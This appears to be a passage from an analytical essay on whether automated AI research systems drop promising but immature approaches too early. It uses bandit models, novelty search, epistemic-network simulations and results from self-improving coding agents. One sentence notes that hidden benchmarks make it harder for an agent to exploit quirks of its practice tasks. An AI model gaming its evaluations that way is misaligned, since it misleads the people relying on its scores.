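If a fifth of the failures also improved rapidly, there would be 1,996 of them. A newcomer with the sign would then have a 16 in 2,012 chance of succeeding, or about 0.8%, and its worth would rise from −0.6 to 0.6. The sign would be well worth using, even though more than 99% of the newcomers with it would fail. But if four-fifths of the failures improved rapidly, there would be 7,984 of them. The chance would then be 16 in 8,000, the same 0.2% that every newcomer started with, so the sign would be worthless even though just as many winners had it as in the first case.

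It would help to take every new approach proposed at the main conferences in a given year and follow them all for two decades, instead of starting from a list of winners. The researcher would have to decide whether slight variations on existing networks count as new, since including thousands of them could raise or lower the base rate. The list would also miss ideas that failed before anyone published them, and some approaches would still be unresolved after two decades. Neural translation took 17 years from its early attempts to a competitive system, so a ten-year study would have recorded it as a failure.

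Even a complete record would show only how approaches fared with the support they received. People choose which approaches to develop partly by how promising they look, so the ones they develop probably have better prospects than the ones they drop. But some dropped approaches may have failed only because nobody worked on them. The pruning argument depends on those approaches, and nobody can use the record to tell them from the hopeless ones. To estimate how many there are, someone would have to pick dropped approaches at random and pay to develop them properly.

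## When choosing the current best loses the later best

No laboratory has the resources to develop every approach properly, so it has to drop some before knowing how good they could become. One way to choose is to drop those with the lowest scores, and computer scientists and philosophers have used simple models to work out when rules like this fail.

### Dropping the worse half

Successive halving is a simple way to choose among many candidates on a limited budget. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015) credits it to Karnin and colleagues. It works like this:

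1. Divide the budget equally among the rounds. Eight candidates need three rounds, because halving eight three times leaves one.
2. Split the round's share equally among the remaining candidates and train each of them further.
3. Score them and drop the worse half.
4. Repeat until one candidate remains.

Suppose the budget is 240,000 training examples, split into three rounds of 80,000. Each of the eight candidates trains on 10,000 examples, the best four train on 20,000 more each, and the last two train on another 40,000 each. The candidates include the incumbent and the newcomer whose error curves cross at about 59,000 examples. The other six are slight variations on the incumbent, with errors between 0.32 and 0.35 after 10,000 examples. The newcomer's error at that point is 0.379, the worst of the eight, so the procedure drops it after the first round.

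If the first cut came at 100,000 examples, the newcomer would stay in, with an error of 0.190 compared with the incumbent's 0.200. But the first round would use 800,000 examples and the whole procedure 2.4 million, ten times as many as before.

A laboratory with a fixed budget can delay the first cut only by starting with fewer candidates. The delay protects slow starters that get a trial, but fewer of them get one. For example, a budget of 102.4 million examples is enough for 1,024 candidates if the first cut comes after 10,000 examples each, but for only 128 if it comes after about 114,000. If one of the 1,024 is a newcomer of this kind and the laboratory picks its 128 at random, it has a seven in eight chance of leaving the newcomer out.

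The newcomer's chances also depend on the other candidates. Suppose the other six are all much worse than both the incumbent and the newcomer. With the original budget of 240,000 examples, the newcomer now wins:

| Examples per remaining candidate | Candidates before the cut | Incumbent error | Newcomer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8 | 0.317 | 0.379 |
| 30,000 | 4 | 0.254 | 0.272 |
| 70,000 | 2 | 0.215 | 0.211 |

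The slow starter comes second in the first two rounds, which is good enough to survive, and by the third it is ahead. A research system that produces many small variations on the incumbent would fill the top half with them, and a slow starter would be eliminated.

A laboratory that doesn't know how large a budget it needs can start small and keep doubling it. All the runs together use less than twice as many examples as the last one. After the 240,000-example budget has doubled three times, the first cut comes at 80,000 examples, where the newcomer is ahead. But each earlier run also produces a winner, and its results give the laboratory no particular reason to double again.

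### Options that improve with use

Choices like this are called bandit problems, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. A player faces several machines, or arms, and can learn what an arm pays only by pulling it. In the standard version, each arm's average payout stays the same, so past payouts are a fair guide to future ones.

In an *improving* bandit problem, an arm's reward grows the more the player pulls it. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) uses the arms to represent algorithms or technologies that get better with investment. Past rewards can be misleading because the arm was less developed when it produced them.

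Suppose arm A always gives a reward of 0.60. Arm B gives 0.01 on the first pull, 0.02 on the second and so on, up to 1.00 on the hundredth pull and every pull after that. B starts giving more than A on its 61st pull, but its average reward doesn't overtake A's until the 124th. *Thompson Sampling-like Algorithms for Stochastic Rising Bandits* (2025) defines a quantity of this kind, the number of pulls the best arm needs before its average reward is higher than another arm's.

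Over 1,000 pulls, a player would earn 600 from A and about 950 from B. Over 100 pulls, the player would earn 60 from A and about 50 from B. So A is the right choice only for a player who expects to stop soon.

Sometimes no procedure can avoid the mistake. *Nearly-tight Approximation Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (2024) describes a set of arms in which one gives no reward for the first half of the available pulls and a reward of 1 on every pull after that, while the others never give any reward. By the time a player could tell the good arm from the others, it would be too late to benefit from it.

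The paper therefore assumes diminishing returns, meaning that each further pull of an arm adds no more to its payout than the one before. An arm can't improve faster later than it is improving now, so a player can safely drop a poor arm that has almost stopped improving. Even so, the paper reports that with k arms, a procedure that makes no random choices can guarantee only about 1/k of the best possible reward. This is the worst case, and such a procedure would do better on most sets of arms.

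The crossing curves have diminishing returns, but assuming so helps very little at 10,000 examples. The newcomer is improving fast enough at that point that it could still overtake the incumbent. The other newcomer, from the earlier example, has the same score and is also improving fast enough, but it never catches up. The player would therefore have to keep both.

Real approaches don't always have diminishing returns either. Convolutional networks were two decades old when rectification doubled their score on Caltech-101, a gain that anyone assuming diminishing returns would have ruled out.

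### Searching a maze without looking for the exit

Successive halving and bandit problems start with a fixed list of options. Researchers also have to invent new ones, usually by changing existing ones. Selection by score can then also fail when the route to a good solution passes through worse ones.

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested this with simulated robots in a maze. A small neural network controlled each robot, using sensors for nearby walls and for the direction of the goal. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT repeatedly selected some of the networks, altered or combined them, and tested the results. The researchers compared three ways of selecting:

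- *By the goal.* A robot scored higher the closer it finished to the goal.
- *By novelty.* A robot scored higher the further it finished from the places where other robots had finished. The score was the average distance to its nearest neighbours among the current robots and an archive of unusual earlier ones.
- *At random.* Scores had nothing to do with what the robot did.

Both mazes had dead ends that came close to the goal. In the harder maze, a robot had to move well away from the goal before reaching it, so selecting robots for closeness to the goal favoured those that got stuck in a dead end. Each method had 40 runs, with up to 250,000 robots in each run.

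| Selection | Medium maze: runs solved | Hard maze: runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| By the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| By novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| At random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

On the medium maze, the search for novelty took about 18,000 robots on average and the search for the goal about 56,000. On the hard maze, selecting for the goal was no better than selecting at random.

NEAT gives new designs some protection because networks compete mainly with others of similar structure, but that was not enough on the hard maze. In another test, Lehman and Stanley rewarded robots for having an unusual goal score instead of a high one. This solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs, so the score was more useful as a way to find variety than as a target to maximize.

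The success of novelty search depended on the maze being enclosed. When the researchers removed two outer walls, robots could always finish somewhere new by wandering in a slightly different direction. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and goal-based selection did so in 2, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The number of measurements used to describe a robot's behaviour mattered less. In the enclosed maze, Lehman and Stanley recorded each robot's position 200 times during its run, so 400 numbers described its behaviour instead of two. Novelty search still found the goal consistently, with no significant loss of speed. Lehman and Stanley suggest this was because NEAT starts with simple networks, which can't produce endless chaotic variations.

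Research is more like the maze without outer walls, because a method can be new and useless in endless ways. The researchers knew to compare robots by their final positions, whereas nobody has an equally good measure of how different two learning methods are. They could also recognise success at once, because a robot that reached the goal had solved the maze. Novelty would be a reason to keep the new method with the crossing curve in the pool at 10,000 examples, but someone would still have to train it on far more before its advantage showed.

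### Dividing the work

A community can pursue several approaches at once even if each scientist can work on only one. *Network Models in Philosophy of Science* (2013), a set of lecture slides, summarises the philosopher Philip Kitcher's argument that scientists who want fame may produce more successful science than those who care only about the truth.

In a made-up example, ten scientists can choose between two methods of solving a problem. With n people working on it, the established method succeeds with probability 0.8(1 − 0.5ⁿ) and the new one with probability 0.4(1 − 0.5ⁿ). If each scientist chooses the method more likely to work, all ten join the established one, and the chance of a solution is 0.80.

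Now suppose that whoever solves the problem shares the credit equally with everyone else using the same method. The tenth person to join the established method could expect a tenth of 0.80, or 0.08, but could expect 0.20 by working alone on the new method. People therefore switch to the new method until it has three people and the established one has seven, at which point nobody gains by switching. If the two methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is now 0.87.

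The new paradigm gets three workers even though everyone agrees that it is less likely to succeed. In a single system that assigns all the work, competition for credit would not produce this split, but the system could choose it deliberately. To do so, it would need a rough estimate of the new paradigm's chance of success, which is hard to get.

### When scientists hear too much from one another

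Scientists can also abandon a good option because of bad luck. *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (Zollman, 2007) simulates this. Doctors, for instance, might know that an old drug works half the time, but not whether a new one is slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, those who think the new drug is better prescribe it and share their results with the colleagues they are connected to. Everyone then uses Bayes's rule to update their beliefs based on the results they have seen. If they all come to prefer the old drug, nobody tries the new one again, so they get no further evidence that could correct a mistake.

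In the original simulations, the new drug worked 50.1% of the time and each doctor treated 1,000 patients per round. With a difference that small, about 46% of batches make the better drug look worse. When everyone sees every result, a run of misleading batches can lead the whole group to give up the better drug. When the doctors form a ring and each hears only from two neighbours, some of them are likely to miss the misleading results and continue testing. Zollman found that groups with fewer connections were more likely to settle on the better option but took longer.

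*The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2009) found that strong initial beliefs can also keep both options in use long enough for a group of scientists to settle on the better one. But if those scientists share little information, their disagreement can last indefinitely.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the simulations over a much wider range of conditions. With ten scientists each running 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage was less than two percentage points when the better option worked 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%. The advantage also shrank in larger groups. With 100 scientists and a better option that worked 50.1% of the time, the fully connected group found that option in 99.12% of simulations, taking 20 rounds on average. The ring always found it, but needed 1,977 rounds.

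Limiting communication helps only when the group is small, each batch of data is small or the options are very hard to tell apart. Otherwise it mostly wastes time. Rosenstock and colleagues also point out better remedies for the difficult cases. Scientists could demand more data before dropping an option, or some of them could keep testing the less promising one while sharing everything they learn.

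The usual historical example of harm from too much communication is also doubtful. In 1954, a large study by the gastroenterologist Palmer found no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people. Philosophers have argued that doctors abandoned the largely correct idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers because this study circulated widely. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) analysed the medical literature from the decade before Palmer's study and concluded that researchers had already abandoned the idea. They add that other examples may be hard to find.

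The model fits young approaches poorly for a more basic reason. Its better drug is better from the start, and only chance hides this, whereas an immature approach really is worse at first. More data would therefore only make the scientists surer that they should drop the approach. Of the two remedies, only continued work on the less promising option would help.

### Three kinds of AI advice

Most research involves many choices, and some pay off only in combination. Suppose a team is considering a new training method and a new chip. Its model scores 0.6 with neither, 0.4 with the method alone, 0.5 with the chip alone and 0.9 with both. If the team starts with neither, changes one thing at a time and keeps only improvements, it will never reach 0.9.

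An *NK landscape* is a larger version of this problem. A strategy consists of N yes-or-no decisions. Its score is the average of N contributions, one from each decision, and each contribution depends on that decision and K others. When K is zero, a team can settle each decision separately. When K is large, many strategies can't be improved by changing any one decision, even though much better strategies exist.

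Copying the most successful team is not always the best way to search such a landscape. In *Better than Best*, simulated groups could do better when members copied a randomly chosen solution that beat their own than when they always copied the best one they knew of. The random choice kept more solutions in use for longer.

*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) uses an NK landscape to study what happens when researchers take advice from AI. Its main results come from communities of 100 agents, each representing a research team, with N = 20 and K = 9, which allows just over a million strategies. The AI can advise on ten "computational" decisions, such as which prediction software to use in drug discovery, but not on the other ten, such as how to involve patients in a trial.

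Every team starts with a random strategy and does one thing per round. In 10% of rounds on average, it looks at the teams it is connected to and copies the most successful one if that team is doing better. Otherwise, it either asks the AI or tries changing one decision within its own expertise. It adopts a change only if its score improves. The researchers compared three kinds of advice:

- *Uniform* advice is to copy all ten computational decisions of the team with the highest score.
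- *Randomised* advice is to copy those of a team picked at random from the top tenth.
- *Personalised* advice is to change whichever single computational decision would most improve this particular team's score.

They ran each setting 1,000 times and compared the teams' average score with that of a community without AI. They also varied how often teams asked the AI and how modular the problem was. Modularity is the share of dependencies that stay within the same group of ten decisions, and it ranged from 0.6 to 1. At 1, the computational decisions can be settled without considering the others.

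| Advice | Separability of 0.8 or more | Separability of 0.7 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Helps, mostly at low to moderate use | Little benefit at best, harmful at high use |
| Randomised | Helps in fully separable problems, even at high use | Little benefit at best, harmful at high use |
| Personalised | Helps, but less in fully separable problems | Helps substantially |

Uniform advice caused harm in two ways. First, teams adopted the early leader's decisions before anyone had found better ones. Second, when the problem was not separable, the leader's computational decisions often didn't suit another team's remaining decisions. That team rejected the advice, but had lost a round it could have spent exploring. On average, uniform advice reduced the variety of strategies by 25%. This was not always bad, because in separable problems the teams were often converging on something good.

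The effect also depended on the teams' own expertise. Uniform advice clearly helped teams in the first tenth of the rounds, whether they could explore 5 or 15 of the 20 decisions themselves. By the end, teams that could explore 5 had kept a small gain, while those that could explore 15 often did worse than similar teams without AI. Anyone who judged the advice by its early results would have recommended it to both kinds of team.

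Randomised advice helped only partly. It kept teams from all copying the same leader, but in less separable problems it only changed which unsuitable advice each team received. To check that suitability was the cause, Fazelpour and colleagues still had each team copy all ten decisions from another team, but had the AI choose the source that suited it best. This did substantially better than uniform advice.

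Personalised advice avoided both problems in most settings, and at low use it preserved or slightly increased variety. It was weaker in fully separable problems, probably because it always recommended the best next step and so led teams to the nearest good strategy rather than a better one further away. A version that could change two decisions at once did better. Teams also gained more when they focused their own exploration on the decisions the AI couldn't help with.

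Uniform advice is the closest of the three to a field that copies whatever tops the leaderboard. The success of personalised advice depends on the unrealistic assumption that the AI has complete information about each team's strategy and can predict exactly how any single change will affect the team's score. Personalised advice did only slightly worse when the researchers made some of the AI's recommendations random, but its other recommendations were still correct. The teams can also judge any suggestion immediately and correctly, whereas real researchers often want advice because they can't do that.

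The simulation also assumes that people choose their own strategies and the AI advises them, so it doesn't show what would happen if the AI ran the experiments and made the decisions itself.

### A fixed idea of success

None of these models includes everything that made new paradigms hard to judge in the past. In the bandit models, an option improves only through work on that option, not through outside developments such as the graphics chips that helped neural networks. In Zollman's simulation and the NK landscape, a team can find a better option, but each option's score stays the same however long people work on it.

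Each model also has a fixed problem. The error rate is always measured on the same task, the maze always has the same goal, and the NK landscape stays the same throughout a run. A new paradigm can change which problems researchers in a field consider important, as when chemists stopped asking why metals resemble one another.

A simulation could include this by changing the landscape partway through. A strategy that had scored badly might then become one of the best, and a community that had kept some teams on it would be better prepared. But the modeller would have to decide how often the landscape changes and how much of it changes each time, and those choices would largely determine how much variety was worth keeping.

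## Whether automated research selects by existing benchmark scores

The pruning argument's third premise is that automated research keeps or drops approaches based on their scores on existing benchmarks, before new approaches have matured. Whether this is true depends on how people design the system. Some systems keep a change only if it improves one score, while others store weaker candidates in an archive and may return to them. In a few recent experiments, researchers have instead given an agent an open question and let it decide which ideas to pursue.

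Most published work on automated research gives the system a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) give examples that include training a small language model faster, competing in data-science contests and raising a model's scores on question-answering tests. In each case a program can check the result. They say they don't know how much progress at the leading AI companies comes from raising well-defined scores and how much from open-ended research.

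### Loops that keep only improvements

In 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a program that lets an AI agent run experiments on a single graphics processor. The agent edits one file containing the training code for a small transformer. After each version of the model trains for five minutes, the program measures how well it predicts text it hasn't seen. The score is in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model would need to encode each byte of that text, so lower is better.

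The agent might make the network ten layers deep, for example, and it keeps the change only if the score improves. Otherwise, according to *Autoresearch*, a guide to the program's code, the agent restores the previous version and writes "discard" in a log. Because the trials are so short, the agent runs about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight.

This is close to the system the third premise describes. Any model that assigns probabilities to text can be scored, whether or not it is a transformer. But the agent starts with a transformer, and a rival design would have five minutes to beat the best version found so far. In the earlier example of crossing error curves, the newcomer moved ahead at about 59,000 training examples. If five minutes of training covered 10,000 examples, the loop would drop it. A half-hour trial would be just long enough for the newcomer to move ahead, but the agent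 would then run two experiments an hour instead of 12.

An agent that reads the log could try a failed idea again. But each new change builds on the best version, so two changes that help only in combination will both fail unless the agent happens to make them together.

AIDE², from the company Weco, applies a similar rule to the research system itself. It changes the tools and instructions that an automated experiment loop uses, and Kirgis and colleagues report that it keeps the changes that improve scores on separate benchmarks. The agent can't see these benchmarks, which makes it harder to succeed by exploiting quirks of the tasks it practises on, but hiding them doesn't help an idea that scores poorly at first.

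*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) presents a way to score code edits before running them. This could save a lot of computing time, but a system that skipped every low-scoring edit would reject some ideas without even a five-minute trial.

### Archives that keep weaker candidates

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, works with a population of programs instead of a single best one. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a language model alters some of the better programs, and fixed code runs and scores each new program. People write the scoring code, so AlphaEvolve can work on any problem for which they can define a score.

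It also has ways of preserving variety, and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions two. In an *island model*, separate groups of programs evolve mostly apart, so one early success can't take over every group. *MAP-Elites* sorts programs into bins by features such as length and keeps the best in each bin. Suppose the best short program scores 90 and the best long one scores 70. A loop that kept only the top scorer would drop the long program, but MAP-Elites would keep both.

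This protects a new program only if the other programs in its bin score lower. If an established program of the same length and complexity scores 71, AlphaEvolve discards a new one that scores 70. Only correct programs with top rankings enter the database, so AlphaEvolve still selects by score, but less narrowly than autoresearch.

The Darwin Gödel Machine gives poor performers more of a chance. It starts with one coding agent, consisting of a language model and the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. An agent edits its own software to produce a new agent, which the system then tests on programming tasks. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, ran it for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. In SWE-bench, agents fix problems in existing Python projects, and Polyglot consists of programming tasks in several languages.

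The archive accepts every new agent that runs and can still edit code, whatever its score. When choosing which agent to modify next, the system favours agents with high scores and agents that have produced few others, but every agent in the archive has some chance. Suppose an agent's chance is proportional to its score divided by one plus the number of agents it has produced. An agent that scores 50% and has produced four others gets a weight of 0.10, while one that scores 40% and has produced none gets 0.40, so the lower-scoring agent is four times as likely to be chosen.

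The share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, but each had descendants that outscored every earlier agent. A loop that accepted only improvements would have discarded both.

It is hard to say how much the final agent owed to them, since a strict loop might have reached 50% by another route. The dips could also partly reflect chance. If an agent has a 40% chance of solving each of 60 tasks, its score will typically vary by about six points from one test to the next. An archive is useful either way, because it keeps agents that scored low through bad luck as well as those that were still immature.

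Zhang and colleagues also ran a version without an archive, and it did worse on both benchmarks. But this version always built on its latest working agent, even if that agent was worse than the one before. A bad edit therefore made further progress harder. Autoresearch would have undone the edit, so this experiment doesn't show that an archive is better than keeping only the best version.

A later comparison by Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, comes closer. They gave the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), the Darwin Gödel Machine and their own system the same starting agent and up to 800 task attempts. Zhang and colleagues describe SICA as a hill-climbing design, meaning one that keeps moving to whatever scores better now.

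| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks (% solved) | Polyglot (% solved) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0 | 20.3 |
| SICA | 50.0 | 25.4 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3 | 27.1 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7 | 30.5 |

Systems that look beyond the current best rank higher, but the gaps are small. On SWE-bench, a 3.3-point gap is two tasks out of 60, and SICA ran into repeated errors there before using half its budget. On Polyglot, where SICA didn't have this problem, the Darwin Gödel Machine beat it by less than two points.

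The archive also lasts only as long as the run, which took about two weeks for the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench. That is long compared with a five-minute trial, but very short compared with the two decades that convolutional networks went without rectification.

### Does an agent's score predict its descendants' scores?

Wang and colleagues built the Huxley-Gödel Machine because they doubted that a high-scoring agent is necessarily a good one to build on. To check, they took the family tree of agents that each system had produced and compared the system's rating of each agent at the time with the score its best descendant later achieved. SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine base their ratings on the agent's own performance.

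The table shows the correlations between the rating and the best descendant's score. A correlation of 1 would mean the rating predicted the score perfectly, and 0 would mean the two were unrelated. The weighted figures give more weight to ratings based on more test results.

| System | SWE-bench: weighted | SWE-bench: unweighted | Polyglot: weighted | Polyglot: unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
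| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

For the systems that rely on an agent's own performance, the correlations range from 0.27 to 0.44. To get a feel for these numbers, imagine choosing between two agents at random from the tree. If the ratings and the descendants' scores follow a joint bell curve with correlation r, the agent with the higher rating also has the better best descendant with probability

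1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where the arcsine is in radians. A correlation of 0.27 gives 59%, and 0.44 gives 65%. Tossing a coin would give 50%. An agent's own performance is therefore useful for choosing what to develop, but a system that relied on it would often pick the wrong one.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by its whole *clade*, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants:

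rating = tasks passed by the clade ÷ tasks attempted by the clade

Suppose agent A passed 4 of 10 tasks, and its two descendants passed 12 of 20 and 18 of 30. Its clade passed 34 of 60, or 57%. Agent B passed 6 of 10, but its two descendants passed 9 of 20 and 12 of 30, so its clade passed 27 of 60, or 45%. A system that selected by the agents' own scores would build on B, whereas the Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour A.

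This rating includes information about descendants, so it might be expected to predict the best descendant's score. To make the test fair, Wang and colleagues left out the branch containing the best descendant. The correlation was still higher than for the other systems, though on SWE-bench much of the advantage came from the weighting. Without the weighting, the SWE-bench correlation was 0.51, which means choosing correctly about 67% of the time, compared with 65% for SICA.

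A clade rating measures an agent's promise, which is a practical answer to the complaint that automated systems can only select by present performance. But a new agent has no descendants, so its clade rating is just its own score. The system partly makes up for this with *Thompson sampling*. For each agent, it draws a plausible success rate at random, given the results so far, and builds on the agent with the highest draw. An agent with few results can draw a high rate by luck, so unproven agents get some chances, mostly early in the run. The system still has to build and test a few of an agent's descendants before the clade rating adds anything to the agent's own score.

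Another weakness of these systems, according to *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), is that each edit usually responds to one agent's attempt at one task, often a recent failure. The paper's method compares results across several tasks and lineages before an agent changes its code.

This evidence about paradigms is only indirect, because nobody had set these systems up to propose or discard an alternative to neural networks. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes this line of research as a search through designs for the harness, the software around a language model. Wang and colleagues kept the model's architecture and weights fixed, and Zhang and colleagues left retraining the model to future work. The improvements that the Darwin Gödel Machine found were changes such as editing part of a file instead of replacing all of it, or making several attempts and choosing the best.

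The correlations could be higher for whole paradigms, because agents that share most of their code have fairly similar scores, and a narrow range of scores tends to lower a correlation. A gap of 40 points between two paradigms might therefore be more informative than a gap of three points between two versions of the same agent. The correlations could also be lower, because the descendants came from edits to the same software and faced the same tasks. Over 20 years, a new approach can benefit from larger datasets, better chips and ideas from other fields, none of which shows up in its first scores.

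### Agents with an open question

When research has no single score to improve, an agent has to decide for itself whether an idea has failed. Kirgis and colleagues tested this with the research questions from two unpublished papers. One was about how far people can describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data, such as TabPFN, is receiving data unlike its training data.

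For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own language-model use, and separate computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission. They gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the table paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. The agent working on personas had planned to explore for 42 hours and compare three methods. It tested the first one quickly, saw some positive results, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The agent working on tables ruled out all six approaches it tried within 14 hours, using small tests and artificial data. It then decided to argue that no such detector could exist.

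Small tests are a risky way to rule out ideas. Suppose an existing method is right 80% of the time and a new one 85%, and an agent tries each on a separate set of 50 examples. The new method would fail to score higher in about 30% of such tests. With 1,000 examples each, this would happen less than 1% of the time. An agent that began with its most original idea and moved on after every disappointing test would tend to end up with one of its duller ideas, which is roughly what Kirgis and colleagues saw. David Africa, one of the experts, wrote that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

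Once the two agents had chosen a direction, they stuck to it. They were told to send drafts to AI reviewers, and the system's built-in reviewer accepted none of their drafts in 15 rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started over, though they had the tools to do so and finished with more than half of their language-model budget unspent. When one outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, both agents gave its opinion too much weight.

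So these agents dropped promising ideas too early and kept weak ones too long. This supports the part of the third premise about timing, but not the part about benchmarks, because the agents had no leaderboard score to improve and judged ideas by tests they had made themselves.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the experts knew an AI had written the work they were grading. The agents also had to produce a paper and could not report that they had found nothing, which may have pushed them towards negative results. In their summary, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the researchers acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate about self-improving AI, which could have influenced the study. Some co-authors attribute the agents' results to a lack of creativity, while others think the agents became locked into their early conclusions.

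GPT-5.6 Sol, a different model running in different software, had many of the same problems when it attempted the question about tables. Its tests were too small, and it contributed nothing new. But it spent its budget differently. It used up the $3,000 in just over two days, spent most of that time trying different hypotheses, and began to scale up a candidate only after most of the money had gone. The earlier agent stopped exploring too soon, while GPT-5.6 Sol explored for so long that it couldn't afford a proper test, so telling agents to explore more wouldn't be enough.

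After pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues had tried to keep the agents from stopping early by telling them to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a second AI judged that they had done enough. They also asked another model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the software around the agent, but it made sweeping changes based on a single example, much the same mistake the agents had made in their research.

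### Whether varied ideas improve results

Developers who care only about benchmark scores may still have a reason to preserve a variety of ideas. Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, studied agents on MLE-bench, a collection of 75 data-science competitions. The better agents tended to consider more varied ideas. This correlation alone doesn't show that variety improves performance, so the researchers also changed the amount of variety deliberately, and found that more variety led to better results.

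Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *FML-bench*, found a similar pattern in research tasks. Their benchmark had eight, including learning from few examples and protecting private training data. An agent begins with working code for a well-known method and tries to improve it over many rounds. To measure variety, the researchers converted each version of the code into a list of numbers e₁ to eₙ, so that similar programs got similar lists, and calculated

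D = (1/n) × the sum over all n versions of the distance between eₜ and the average list

If the lists were single numbers, four versions at 4, 4, 5 and 5 would have a diversity of 0.5, while versions at 1, 1, 1 and 9 would have a diversity of 3. Agents that explored broadly had higher diversity and performed better, and on several tasks higher diversity was associated with larger improvements.

Part of this may come from the benchmark's scoring rule. An agent's result is its best score in any round, so bad attempts don't lower it. More varied attempts therefore raise the expected best score even if the average attempt is no better. In the earlier tuning example, the expected best of ten tries was about 1.5 points above the average, and it would be 3.1 points above if the scores varied twice as much. This helps anyone who can test many ideas quickly, but it would help less if each attempt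 took a year.

Varied code is also not the same as varied ideas. Rectification takes about a line of code and would hardly change D, despite its large effect on Caltech-101. An agent could also rewrite most of a program without changing the underlying method. Zou and colleagues chose tasks on which the original method could train and be tested within two hours, so ideas that need much longer to produce good results had little chance of being counted.

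No design is clearly ahead on this benchmark. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) used a later version with 18 tasks to compare a human-designed version of the AIDE research agent with six other agents, including autoresearch and OpenEvolve, an open-source system in the style of AlphaEvolve. The AIDE agent scored highest, but the differences between the leading agents were small compared with the variation between repeated runs. So these results give no strong sign that dropping weak candidates greatly hurts a strict loop's performance, at least on tasks that suit short trials.

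*AgentIdeaBench* (2026) compared ideas that models formed from a supplied reading list with ideas they formed after searching the literature themselves. Searching made the ideas clearer, more specific and more feasible, but their measured originality stayed the same. It also reduced the differences between models in how varied their ideas were, but not in how good they were. Another language model scored the ideas, and its originality scores had the weakest support from human judges, so the originality result is tentative.

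In these studies, variety counts as useful when it improves scores on problems that somebody has already chosen. That gives developers a reason to try many versions of an idea, but much less reason to support an approach that will score below other approaches on those problems for years.

### Giving a system a different target

An automated research system doesn't have to judge ideas by their current scores. In autoresearch, the agent reads its guidance from a text file, so a person could tell it to give unusual ideas longer trials or to return to discarded ones. The Huxley-Gödel Machine already uses a longer-term target, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's designers chose to give it an archive. Its agents can't change the rules for keeping and choosing candidates, though *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the design so that the part that proposes modifications can change.

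Another possible target is the trend in a method's error as it gets more data. In the example with crossing curves, the two newcomers had the same error after 10,000 examples. A system that also tested every method at 1,000 examples could assume that each error keeps falling by the same proportion every time the data grows tenfold, and forecast the errors at a million examples:

| Method | Error at 1,000 | Error at 10,000 | Forecast at 1,000,000 |
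|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 0.502 | 0.317 | 0.126 |
| First newcomer | 0.755 | 0.379 | 0.095 |
| Second newcomer | 0.600 | 0.379 | 0.151 |

The system would keep the first newcomer and drop the second, which is the right choice, and the extra test adds only a tenth to the amount of training data. But the forecast assumes that the trend will hold while the data grows a hundredfold. If the first newcomer's error levelled off at 0.2, the forecast would look just as good, and the system would discover the plateau only by running a much larger test. Forecasting from trends also doesn't work for an approach that needs a new chip or a missing technique before it can improve.

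A system could also ask an AI to judge promise directly, but the evidence that this works is weak so far. The AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment found many of the same faults as the human experts, but the papers were all bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. A test of whether an AI can recognise promise would need both good and bad ideas, including some that looked poor at first and later succeeded. If these were famous historical cases, the AI would probably already know how they turned out.

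Better forecasts would improve the timing, but they would still predict success on an existing benchmark, so they would not help a paradigm whose main advantage lies in problems the benchmark leaves out. Changing the tests along with the candidates might help such a paradigm. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the tasks evolve with the agents, so that the search isn't tied to one fixed objective. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* mentions a small step in this direction, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which evolves a reviewer along with the coding agent. The reviewer gives feedback before the full test, but that test is still the Polyglot benchmark.

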